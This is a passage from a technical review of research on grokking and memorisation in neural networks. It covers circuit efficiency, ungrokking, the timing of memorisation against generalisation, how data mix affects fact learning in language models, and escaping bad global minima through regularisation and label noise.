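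*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) calls a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. Even after every answer is right, greater confidence lowers the training loss, which pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. Suppose the memorising circuit needs squared weights totalling 200 to reach a certain confidence and the general circuit needs 100. Moving from memorising to generalising then lowers the weight-decay penalty without changing the training loss. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the general circuit, and the memorising one shrinks.

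Generalisation is delayed only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this by simulating two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and the other correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent adjusted how much each table contributed. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When both were equally quick to learn, there was no delay. When the general table was less efficient, its contribution never grew and the test loss stayed high.

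The weight decay penalty has to be neither too weak nor too strong for a network to generalise. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) reports 7,560 runs on addition modulo 23 with different learning rates and amounts of weight decay. In one run with a weight decay of about 0.00003, the network memorised and did not generalise. In another, with about 0.00012, it first reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs after 8,300 updates. With about 0.00125, a network reached 94.8% accuracy on its training pairs and then fell back to 20.4%. These runs also had different learning rates, so weight decay may not explain all the difference. But *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) similarly found that only a narrow range of weight decay produced grokking on addition modulo 97. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the circular representation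 forms.

Some networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits in some other way, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking usually takes longer with weaker weight decay but can still happen without it. Nanda and colleagues' networks, however, generalised on this task only with weight decay or another form of regularisation (any technique that discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely).

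### Too few examples

A memorising circuit has to store each new training example, while a general circuit already gets new examples right and doesn't have to change. Varma and colleagues therefore expected memorising to become less efficient as data were added, and tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random labels, so they could only memorise, and others on so much real data that they relied almost entirely on the general circuit. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach the same confidence, while the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied considerably from run to run.

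There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two kinds of circuit are equally efficient. Below it, weight decay should favour memorising, even in a network that has already learned to generalise. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair until they had learned the rule, then continued with only some of the pairs. Accuracy on the removed pairs stayed high if enough pairs remained, but fell almost to zero below a fairly sharp threshold, an effect they call "ungrokking". The threshold was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as their theory predicts, because stronger weight decay does not change which circuit is more efficient.

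They also trained 200 new networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly more than their estimate of the critical size. At least six finished with clear but partial generalisation, one with 83% accuracy on unseen pairs. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or paused at several levels, before generalising fully.

Below the critical size, a memorised solution is a bad minimum as defined earlier, since further training on the same data does not move the network out of it. The ungrokked networks started at the general solution and left it because memorised answers gave a lower total loss, so the cause is not that the network can't reach the general solution. More data would change which solution has the lower loss. Just above the critical size, a network whose accuracy hasn't changed for a million epochs may still be on its way to generalising, so it is easy to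 conclude wrongly that it is trapped.

With plenty of data, the delay disappears. Nanda and colleagues found that training and test loss then fell together.

### Timing the two processes

Efficiency helps explain which solution lasts, but not which one a network finds first. Song and Ye found that networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their training data often do not memorise first, and can generalise without delay. They propose that the order depends on how fast the network memorises and how fast it generalises, which they timed separately.

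They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of all the divisions modulo a prime, using ten primes from 97 to 139 and ten runs for each combination. The generalisation time, T_gen, is the number of epochs a network takes to get 99% of the unseen divisions right. To measure the memorisation time, T_mem, they trained networks of the same sizes on an equal number of random examples and counted the epochs until a network fitted 99% of them.

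T_mem depended mainly on how much of a network's capacity the data would fill:

T_mem ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.11 *f*), where *f* = bits in the data / bits of capacity

For the prime 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 divisions, excluding division by zero, and half of these is 6,328. The vocabulary has 115 tokens (113 numbers and two symbols), so a random answer contains log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, and 6,328 answers contain about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network with 200,000 parameters can hold 157,000 bits, which gives *f* = 0.276 and a T_mem of about 259 epochs. With one million parameters, *f* falls to 0.055 and T_mem to about 22 epochs, so a network five times larger memorises the same data nearly twelve times faster.

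Song and Ye also timed a few additional networks on the same amount of random data, two runs at each size:

| Parameters | Share of capacity filled (*f*) | T_mem from the formula | Epochs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114,000 | 0.486 | about 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 146,000 | 0.378 | about 800 | 814 on average |
| 200,000 | 0.276 | about 259 | – |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 | about 22 | – |
| 1,544,000 | 0.036 | about 18 | 17 on average |

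The formula works well for the larger networks but overestimates the speed of the smallest by a factor of about four. This is probably because Song and Ye stopped their main runs after 5,000 epochs and left the unfinished ones out of the fit, which excluded the slowest cases.

They suggest that memorising slows down so steeply because examples interfere with one another. An update that improves one answer may spoil others that depend on the same weights, and repairing those undoes part of the update. Suppose that protecting each stored example blocks *c* directions out of the *P* in which the weights can move. On average, a randomly oriented update then keeps a fraction 1 − *c*/*P* of its squared length after one repair, and after *n* repairs it keeps

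(1 − *c*/*P*)ⁿ ≈ exp(−*nc*/*P*)

With *n* = 6,328 and *c* = 114 (one fewer than the number of possible answers), about 3% survives in a network of 200,000 parameters and 49% in one of a million. If progress is proportional to what survives, the time needed grows exponentially with *n*/*P*, as in the formula. Song and Ye present this only as a possible mechanism. They chose *c* after seeing the results, and real networks don't block directions at random.

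### Why a network with room to memorise may generalise first

The network with 200,000 parameters could hold its training data more than three times over, but would need about 259 epochs to memorise that much random data. Song and Ye's fitted formula for T_gen gives only about 125 epochs for a network of this size. Gradient descent improves the memorising and general solutions at the same time, so the general one should fit the training data first and leave little error for memorising to correct. Memorising can be slow even when a network has room for the data. A network with 99,000 parameters had nearly twice the capacity it needed for the random examples, but after 30,000 epochs it still fitted fewer than 99% of them in both runs.

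As networks get larger, the times needed to memorise (T_mem) and to generalise both fall at first, but T_mem falls faster. The two curves eventually cross, and networks beyond that size should memorise before they generalise. Song and Ye compared the size at the crossing with the size of the smallest network in which all ten runs showed a delay. Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between the two sizes was 0.988, and the crossing predicted the onset of delay better than capacity alone did.

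But the delays began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. For example, with the prime 113, generalising should still have been faster than memorising at 200,000 parameters, yet every run with networks of 138,000 to 155,000 parameters showed a delay of at least two epochs.

A delay of two epochs is also far shorter than the thousands in Nanda and colleagues' experiment. Song and Ye count any delay, even a single epoch, as grokking. In one of their runs with 554,000 parameters, training accuracy reached 99% around epoch 55, and accuracy on unseen divisions did so around epoch 95. Epoch counts in the two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Song and Ye trained on half of the pairs instead of 30% and updated the weights about 13 times per epoch instead of once. Their results concern when a delay begins and do little to explain why some delays become so long.

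The two processes also overlapped in that run, with the general solution forming while the network was still learning its training examples. For division, the network uses patterns similar to the frequencies used in addition. By epoch 25, before the network had fitted its training data, the patterns that the finished network would rely on were already more than one and a half times as strong as the average.

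T_gen therefore includes the effect of any memorising that happens along the way. Memorised answers might delay the general circuit by distorting the weights it needs, or by removing the errors that would otherwise drive learning. They might also help it. Song and Ye did not measure either effect, so we can't tell from their timings whether a network would have generalised sooner if it had memorised less. A test of the claim that memorising traps training would need to determine this.

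Random data is an imperfect way to measure memorising. The random examples had random inputs as well as random answers, so they didn't have the form of real divisions, and two datasets with the same number of bits can differ in how hard they are to fit. The crossing point also depends on how accuracy is measured. Song and Ye measured training accuracy with dropout active, which randomly disables part of the network during training. When accuracy was measured with dropout off, memorising took between a half and a fourteenth of the time, with the greatest difference in narrow networks.

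The correlation held for addition and multiplication with the five primes tested, but the gap between prediction and observation varied with the task and the training settings. For networks with more than two layers, both the crossing and the onset could be located in only 1 of 20 cases. The correlation is also partly built in, because T_gen and the delay come from the same accuracy curves.

Larger primes were a harder test of the fitted formulas. The number of divisions grows roughly with the square of the prime, which makes memorising slower. The formulas implied that above a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193) the curves would never cross, so no network of any size would consistently memorise first. This roughly matched the delays Song and Ye observed. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs, though five networks with primes between 173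 and 191 did. But when they measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed, so the formulas were wrong about the curves. At 197, consistent delays returned when they reduced the training set from half of the pairs to 40% or less.

### Generalisation can collapse again

A network that has learned the general rule can later lose it, even if its training data stay the same. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) repeated two standard experiments for much longer than usual, training a small transformer on addition modulo 113 and another kind of network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Both networks memorised, then generalised, and then lost much of their accuracy on new examples while remaining perfect on the training data. Prakash and Martin call this late loss "anti-grokking".

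Average test accuracy on addition fell from 97% to 68%, and from 100% to 60% in the network they examined in detail. They describe this as a fall to chance, but guessing would give less than 1%.

After the collapse, that network's output, averaged over all the sums, still favoured the correct answer and followed the same few frequencies as before. But those frequencies made up only about 12% of the pattern in its number representations, down from about 89% at its best. The general circuit seems to have survived among a great deal of other activity that often overrode it.

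Prakash and Martin looked for the cause by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix. Shuffling destroys any learned pattern, so if an unusually large eigenvalue remains, a few weights have probably become extremely large. They found no such eigenvalues in the addition network before the collapse and an average of nearly five per layer afterwards. This doesn't show that the large eigenvalues caused the collapse. The digit network also developed a few when trained with weight decay, but its test accuracy fell only slightly and then levelled off. Their earlier paper, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), describes the same levelling off.

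Varma and colleagues' theory explains why a network returns to memorising when its training set shrinks, and it assumes weight decay. It doesn't account for this collapse, because the digit network collapsed on unchanged data without weight decay. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, may therefore help to preserve a general solution as well as to find one. The evidence for this comes only from the digit network, because Prakash and Martin don't state how much weight decay, if any, they used for addition.

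## What larger models, more data and longer training change

Networks that learn modular arithmetic train on the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Language models train on trillions of tokens of varied text, most of it only once or a few times. Model size, data mix and repetition all affect what a model memorises, and not always in the same direction.

### Larger models memorise faster

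Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained language models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and counted the passes over the data each needed to memorise it. They treated a token as memorised if the model, given the text before it, ranked that token above all others. On WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the tokens. This held when models of different sizes used the same learning rate. Song and Ye found the same pattern in much smaller networks trained on arithmetic.

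Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models generally memorised a larger share of their training text before their predictions on held-out text began to get worse. This suggests that larger models don't memorise faster only because they overfit sooner. They also forgot less of their training text as training continued.

However, this measure overstates memorisation. It is in effect the model's accuracy on its training text, which reflects general knowledge of the language as well as stored details. For example, it counts the "of" in "the capital of France" as memorised, although anyone who knows English could predict it. Models memorised nouns and numbers noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives, which is better evidence of storage because names and numbers are hard to predict from grammar alone.

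### Inferring facts that were left out of training

Faster memorising would be a problem if it stopped larger models from learning general rules. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, tested models on facts that follow from other facts. For example, if A is the father of B and B is the father of C, then A is the grandfather of C. They generated large networks of such facts from hidden rules, left some of the deducible facts out of the training data, and asked models to pick the missing person or thing from ten options without writing out their working. They replaced all the names and relations with random numbers, so the wording gave no clues.

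As the models grew from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters, training loss fell steadily. After long training, however, the loss on the missing facts was lowest for models of intermediate size and higher for the smallest and largest. Wang and colleagues relate this U-shaped curve to double descent. But when they judged each model at its best point in training instead of at the end, larger models matched the best result.

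The larger models had therefore found a good solution and then lost it through overfitting, rather than being trapped by memorised facts before finding one. Their decline resembles the late collapse of generalisation in networks that had grokked, though here it depended on model size. The models were also trained without weight decay. In modular arithmetic, weight decay often helped networks settle on general solutions, so long training might do less damage under more usual settings.

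Wang and colleagues then looked for what determines the smallest model that can reach the best result. They found that it grew with a quantity they call graph search entropy:

H(G) = N · (log λ + H_r)

N is the number of people or things in the network of facts, log λ measures how quickly the number of possible routes through it multiplies with each step, and H_r measures the uncertainty about which relation a step will follow. Each additional bit of this entropy required about 124 more parameters, so a model could reason over at most about 1/124 ≈ 0.008 bits per parameter. The fitted line accounted for 85% of the variation in the best model size, and it also came close to the best size for a real database of 310,116 facts.

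The figure of 0.008 bits per parameter is 250 times less than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for storage, but the two figures measure different quantities. Suppose that a network has 10,000 entities, each with eight links to others, two for each of four relations. Then λ is 8, so log₂ λ is 3 bits, and the choice between four relations adds 2 bits. The graph search entropy is 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 bits, which requires about 6.2 million parameters. Storing the same network takes far more bits, because it has 80,000 links and picking out one entity among 10,000 takes 13.3 bits. The links therefore hold about a million bits if they are random. By this count, the model would hold about 0.17 bits per parameter, which is about 12 times less than Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. Reasoning over facts still seems to need more parameters than storing them, but comparing 0.008 with 2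 greatly exaggerates the difference.

Wang and colleagues warn that their results don't apply directly to pretraining on ordinary text. Even in their own experiments, the pattern became noisier when they wrote the facts as sentences.

### Sums that larger networks never learned

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, make the stronger claim that extra capacity leads networks to memorise instead of generalising. They trained four small transformers on 196 single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out the four that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5). They then tested each network ten times on each missing problem. Separately, they trained slightly larger versions of the same networks to recite 50 capital cities.

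| Parameters (arithmetic) | Starting learning rate | Missing problems correct | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 0.01 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0.01 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0.01 | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | 0.00001 | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Only the smallest network solved the missing problems, and only that network could not memorise the capitals. The results were the same when Barron and White gave all the networks the same weight decay and turned dropout off. They then trained the largest network on arithmetic for 1.5 million steps instead of 30,000 to see whether it would grok. It still got none of the missing problems right, and they concluded that memorisation was a stable solution that more training did not overcome.

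This looks like a bad minimum in the sense used here, but it comes from a single long run whose learning rate began at 0.000001, ten times lower than the network's original rate and 10,000 times lower than the smallest network's. Large networks usually need lower rates than tiny ones, but at this rate the weights may have moved very little, even over fifty times as many steps. The two middle networks used the same rate as the smallest and also failed, so the learning rate can't explain every failure. But they trained for only 30,000 steps, which may have been too few to grok.

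The test is also narrow, since all four missing problems involve the same two digits. The smallest network had not learned addition in general. It got no additions and 4.75% of subtractions right on problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits. With so few examples, a table of answers may have been the more efficient solution for the larger networks, as Varma and colleagues' theory predicts below a critical amount of data. If so, the remedy would be to add examples rather than shrink the network.

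When Barron and White trained networks on the arithmetic problems and the capitals together, none solved the problems left out of training. The smallest network now got fewer than 40% of all the arithmetic problems right, so it seems to have lacked the capacity to learn either task when trained on both.

### How the mix of data decides what a model learns

A model with more than enough capacity for a set of facts may still store almost none of them. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model of 70 million parameters on mixtures of ordinary web text and 320,000 invented biographies, like those Allen-Zhu and Li used. When biographies made up a quarter of the training tokens or less, the model could complete almost none of the facts. Above about 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A model of 410 million parameters, trained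 with four times as many biographies, had almost zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the tokens and 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

More training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the mix, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each one about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still close to zero. Lack of capacity can't explain this, because the biographies hold about 15 million bits, at about 47 bits each as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data, and the model's 70 million parameters can store about 140 million.

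Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. Suppose that a model with capacity M has a loss on web text of C + A · M^(−α), where A, C and α are constants. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then lowers the loss by an amount proportional to M^(−(α+1)). One more unit spent on a particular fact lowers the loss in proportion to how often that fact appears. The fact is worth storing only if it appears more often than a threshold frequency:

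f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

In a larger model, extra capacity improves the prediction of web text less, so rarer facts become worth storing. The minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls as a power of model size. A fit to web text predicted an exponent of 1.283, and direct measurement of the threshold gave 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. The open model families Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 showed a similar trend, with Wikipedia page views used to estimate how often facts appear in training text.

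Useless text did much less harm in Allen-Zhu and Li's models after 1,000 exposures. This may be because it competes less for capacity than real web text, which always has more for a model to learn.

The theory predicts that removing some facts from the training data can help a model learn more facts in total, because the remaining ones then appear more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this. In one case, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When they kept 56.25% of the biographies and repeated those more often, its accuracy rose to 39.81%, but when they kept 62.5%, its accuracy was nearly zero.

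Procedures can have a threshold too. Gu and colleagues took a collection of mathematical web pages and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. As with the biographies, models could not do the calculation until they were large enough, or until the collection made up enough of the training mix. The models couldn't rely on having seen the answers, because the coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which allows about 99 million different problems. Failure to learn a procedure therefore doesn't by itself show that memorised facts got in the way, since the procedure may have been too rare in the data.

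Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, compared the value of a larger model with the value of more data. The computation needed for training is roughly

B = 6 · p · t

where p is the number of parameters and t is the number of training tokens. With a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, for example, a model of 100 million parameters can train on 10 billion tokens, and a model twice as large can train on only 5 billion. The researchers trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters under nine different budgets and measured how well they predicted the correct answers to knowledge questions and programming problems. For the same budget, knowledge questions favoured larger models with less data, while programming favoured smaller models with more.

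The original training data contained about three times as much text rich in facts as code, which might have caused the difference, so Roberts and colleagues varied the share of each. Increasing the share of either kind of text increased the best model size for that skill, but at equal shares the best size was still larger for knowledge than for code. They suggest that facts are harder to compress. However, they ran this check only with their smallest compute budget. Code is also an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, because programming requires remembering the names of functions and libraries.

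### Improvement after the training loss has levelled off

If a language model in pretraining meets most of its text only once, it is not obvious that it could grok at all. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation in ten saved versions of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised from step t* onwards if, at every later version, its loss was below a small threshold and close to its final value:

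loss(t) ≤ ε and |loss(t) − loss(T)| ≤ δ for all t ≥ t*

Here T is the last saved version, and the researchers chose small values for ε and δ. They compared the timing with how well the model performed on tests of mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry after it was lightly fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The model memorised different passages at different times, and its test performance began to improve steadily only after it had memorised enough passages. Mathematics and programming required many more memorised passages than the other two subjects. Li and colleagues also grouped training passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when it began to answer them consistently, then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the questions jumped after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages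 memorised later. They call this local grokking because each group has its own delay.

The main difficulty is the definition of memorising. As with Tirumala and colleagues' measure, a low and stable loss may only mean that a passage is easy to predict. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss may settle on text the model has yet to train on, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation, as this report would. The grouping also creates some of the pattern, because if researchers collect the questions that a model starts to answer consistently at a certain step, accuracy on them is bound to rise around that step.

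The model's internal changes are more informative. OLMoE contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. Li and colleagues recorded which experts handled each passage at every layer, then counted the changes needed to turn one passage's sequence of experts into another's. This number kept falling after the loss had levelled off, so passages increasingly shared the same experts. Its correlation with test accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98, but with at most ten saved versions of the model, any two quantities that change steadily over training would correlate strongly. The results show that useful changes can continue after the loss on a passage stops falling, but not that the model first stored the passage and then replaced it with a rule.

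### Puzzles that models memorise and learn to solve

Fine-tuning often repeats a small set of examples many times, which makes memorising easier to study. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. The only consistent answer is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Jacob said instead that Oliver is a knight, both would have to be knaves.

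Because a computer can generate, alter and solve such puzzles automatically, the researchers could run perturbation tests on a large scale. Their memorisation score is

accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still gets right after the change. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles but only 400 of those in their changed versions, its score is (900 − 400)/1,000 = 0.5.

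Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, mostly on sets of 1,000 logic puzzles. Memorisation scores on the training set reached about 0.5 for puzzles with eight people. As the models memorised more of their training puzzles, they also became better at new ones, even when the training data gave only the answers, with no reasoning steps. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved performance on puzzles with other numbers, which memorising answers alone could not do. The researchers found similar results with a different kind of logic puzzle.

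In the 2024 version of Xie and colleagues' paper, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzles after training on 10,000 others with answers only, up from almost none before training. Guessing would almost never succeed, because eight people can be knights or knaves in 256 ways.

The memorisation score rises with accuracy, so it makes memorising and reasoning look more closely connected than they may be. Suppose a model at first solves 20% of its training puzzles and fails 90% of those when they are changed. Its score is 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9). Later it solves 90% and fails 60% of those when they are changed, which gives a score of 0.54. The score has tripled, but the share of puzzles it solves in both versions has also risen, from 2% to 36%. In the actual results, consistency also improved while the memorisation score rose.

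As in other perturbation tests, failing the changed version of a puzzle doesn't prove memorisation, so comparing training puzzles with new ones is more useful than the score alone. Models were generally less consistent on training puzzles than on new ones, so they had evidently memorised some answers.

When a puzzle stated that knights always lie, the models almost never solved it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty and ignore the changed rule.

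Memorising didn't stop these models from learning to solve puzzles, but the experiment didn't show that it helped either. The same training updates could have caused both the memorising and the learning. A direct test would be to prevent a model from memorising particular answers and measure whether it learns the procedure faster or more slowly.

### The same accuracy from a narrower range of solutions

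Too much repetition can affect a model in ways that accuracy alone doesn't show. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions. The model solved 75.6% of the GSM8K test problems after three passes over the data and 76.4% after ten, but by then its perplexity on the test set's worked solutions had risen to about four and a half times its earlier value.

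Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so the model was now assigning much lower probabilities to the reference solutions. It could still get the right answer because a problem usually has several valid solutions. To find 15 × 12, for example, someone might add 150 and 30, or double 90. If the reference solution doubles 90, a model that nearly always adds 150 and 30 will have high perplexity on it but can still answer correctly. Ruan and colleagues call this state over-memorisation. They observed it in several models, and on programming and science questions as well. Lower learning rates delayed it but did not prevent it.

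The narrower range of solutions had some drawbacks. When the researchers added a harmless opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together", the model's average accuracy fell to 72.4% after ten training passes, compared with 74.1% after three. Given several attempts at each problem, the model with less training was more likely to get at least one correct answer, which suggests its attempts were more varied.

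On six other sets of mathematics questions, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. About half of this came from one multiple-choice test, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may have had trouble with the answer format. The longer-trained model did better on one of the other five sets. The evidence for worse performance on unfamiliar problems is therefore fairly weak.

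Ruan and colleagues undid much of the damage without more training by averaging the weights from the third and tenth passes. The resulting model solved 78.5% of the GSM8K problems and averaged 61.4% on the other six sets, better than either original. In another experiment, they gave less weight during training to tokens the model already predicted confidently. After ten passes, this model had less than half the perplexity of the one trained normally and did better on the other sets.

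These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues. The models in the puzzle experiments began with little ability to solve the harder puzzles, so repeated training could teach them a procedure while they memorised answers. The mathematics model had learned nearly all it would learn by the third pass, and further repetition mostly made it favour particular solutions more strongly.

### Which effects appear only in small models

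Larger models memorise faster, forget less and store rarer facts, but they don't necessarily rely more on memory to solve problems. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-4o-mini generally had lower memorisation scores than Llama3-8B, even though it fit the training set better. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o-mini's size, so the difference may come from better pretraining rather than more parameters.

The evidence that a larger model can stay stuck with memorised answers comes only from Barron and White's networks, none of which had more than 11 million parameters. Wang and colleagues found that long training harmed larger models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, but those models trained only on artificial or simplified facts, and stopping early avoided the harm. Gu and colleagues found thresholds for storing facts in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters trained on real web text, so these thresholds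 are much more likely to matter in practice. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, none of the models trained in these experiments had more than 13 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's largest models.

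## Whether a network that has memorised can be trained out of it

Barron and White's largest network still failed on the missing sums after 1.5 million steps, but their experiment doesn't show whether a different kind of training would have helped. Other researchers have deliberately made image networks memorise and then tried to train them out of it.

### Four ways to be trapped

People use "trapped in a local minimum" to describe several different situations. Suppose a network is learning two-digit sums and keeps failing on sums outside its training set.

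A network that has memorised may be in a local minimum of the training loss, in which case it still gets some training sums wrong, and larger or noisier steps might get it out. It may instead be in a global minimum that generalises badly, where it gets every training sum right and no lower loss exists. Or it may be on a plateau, where the loss falls in some direction, but so gently that training progresses very slowly. Some of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, then generalised without any change to the training.

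The remaining case arises in reinforcement learning and doesn't depend on the shape of the training loss. If a model's policy is always to recall an answer, it never calculates one, so calculating never earns a reward and the updates never make it more likely.

A memorised solution with zero training loss is a bad global minimum, because the loss cannot go any lower. Each training example raises the score of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives that answer. This factor falls from 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 to 0.0001 when *p* is 0.9999. Training therefore stops for lack of error to correct, whether or not the loss is higher around the solution.

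### Random labels first, true labels second

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu and colleagues deliberately led networks into such a minimum. They copied each training photograph in CIFAR10 several times, blanked out some of the pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. Once a network had fitted these labels, they trained it on the original photographs with their true labels.

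ResNet18, a standard image network, then fitted the true labels perfectly but classified only 56.0% of new photographs correctly, compared with 84.8% when it trained on the true labels from a random start. The pattern was the same for three other kinds of network and three other collections of pictures, with accuracy falling by up to 40 percentage points.

The network had not held on to its memorised answers. With ten classes, a random label is wrong nine times in ten, and training on the true labels corrected all of these errors. But it did so with very small changes to the weights. Liu and colleagues measured the distance from a starting point W₁ to a final setting W₂ as

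d(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁ − W₂‖ / ‖W₂‖

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. ResNet18 moved 0.95 from a random start, but only 0.21 from the weights that had fitted random labels.

The same paper shows how this can go wrong with a small example, in which a network learns to separate two well-spaced clusters of 50 points each. From a random start, the network draws a simple boundary about halfway between the clusters. If it first learns random labels, its boundary winds around individual points. Training on the true labels then moves the boundary just far enough to put each point on the correct side. The boundary still winds and passes very close to some points, so new points near it can easily fall on the wrong side. Once the network classifies every training point correctly and confidently, reducing the loss does not require a straighter boundary.

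### How regularisation frees the network

Liu and colleagues then added three standard techniques, alone and in combination. Weight decay is the penalty on large weights that helps networks to grok. Data augmentation shows the network randomly cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. Momentum carries part of each update over into the next. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, accuracy on new photographs was as follows:

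| Added to plain gradient descent | Random start | Random labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Data augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Weight decay and augmentation both change which solutions are minima. Weight decay keeps shrinking large weights after the training loss has reached zero, as it does in grokking. Augmentation acts through the training loss itself, because a decision boundary that winds around particular photographs may misclassify shifted or mirrored copies of them, and gradient descent can then correct those mistakes. Liu and colleagues do not establish the exact mechanism.

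With all three techniques, ResNet18 ended at a distance of 12.4 from the memorised weights. This distance is divided by the size of the final weights, so a value this high is possible only if the memorised weights were at least eleven times as large as the final ones. Little of the original solution can have survived such a reduction, so training seems to have worked largely by erasing what the network had memorised.

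Momentum is harder to explain this way, because it adds no penalty and no new pictures. Liu and colleagues write that each technique alone falls short of the accuracy from a random start, but their own figures for momentum show a gap of only 0.2 points. At their setting, momentum makes steps in a consistent direction about ten times larger, which may be enough to leave the neighbourhood of the memorised solution. They used only standard learning rates and acknowledge that plain gradient descent might also escape with unusually large ones.

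These results show that memorising can do lasting damage, but only under training that hardly anyone uses for image networks. The memorising was also extreme. Adding more randomly labelled copies of each photograph made the damage worse under plain training but made no difference when the researchers used all three techniques.

### Escaping with label noise

Plain stochastic gradient descent already includes some randomness, because each update uses a different batch of examples. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) explain in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* why this randomness can't move a network away from a memorised solution with zero loss. Every example has a gradient of zero there, so the weights stay the same whichever batch is used.

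Their remedy is to keep changing the labels. At every step, the training program draws a batch and gives each example in it a wrong label with a fixed probability. In the memorisation experiments, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues noted that their networks could fit random labels because the labels stayed the same from one pass to the next. A network cannot memorise labels that change each time, so the loss never settles at zero and the weights keep moving.

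The movement is random, but it has a direction on average. Take a loss with two weights, *x* and *y*:

L = ½ · s(*y*) · *x*²

The loss is zero wherever *x* = 0, so the bottom of this valley is a line of global minima, and s(*y*) is the steepness of the walls at each point along it. The slope along the valley is ½ · s′(*y*) · *x*², where s′ is the rate at which the steepness changes with *y*. This slope is zero on the valley floor, so a network there does not move. If noise keeps pushing *x* away from zero, *x*² is positive on average, and gradient descent moves the network along the valley towards less steep walls.

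Damian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training with label noise behaves approximately like gradient descent on L + λR, where R penalises sharp minima and λ = ησ²/B. Here η is the learning rate, σ² the strength of the noise and B the batch size. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the total curvature over all directions. (Merullo and colleagues, who removed memorised text from a language model, instead compared the curvature of separate directions.)

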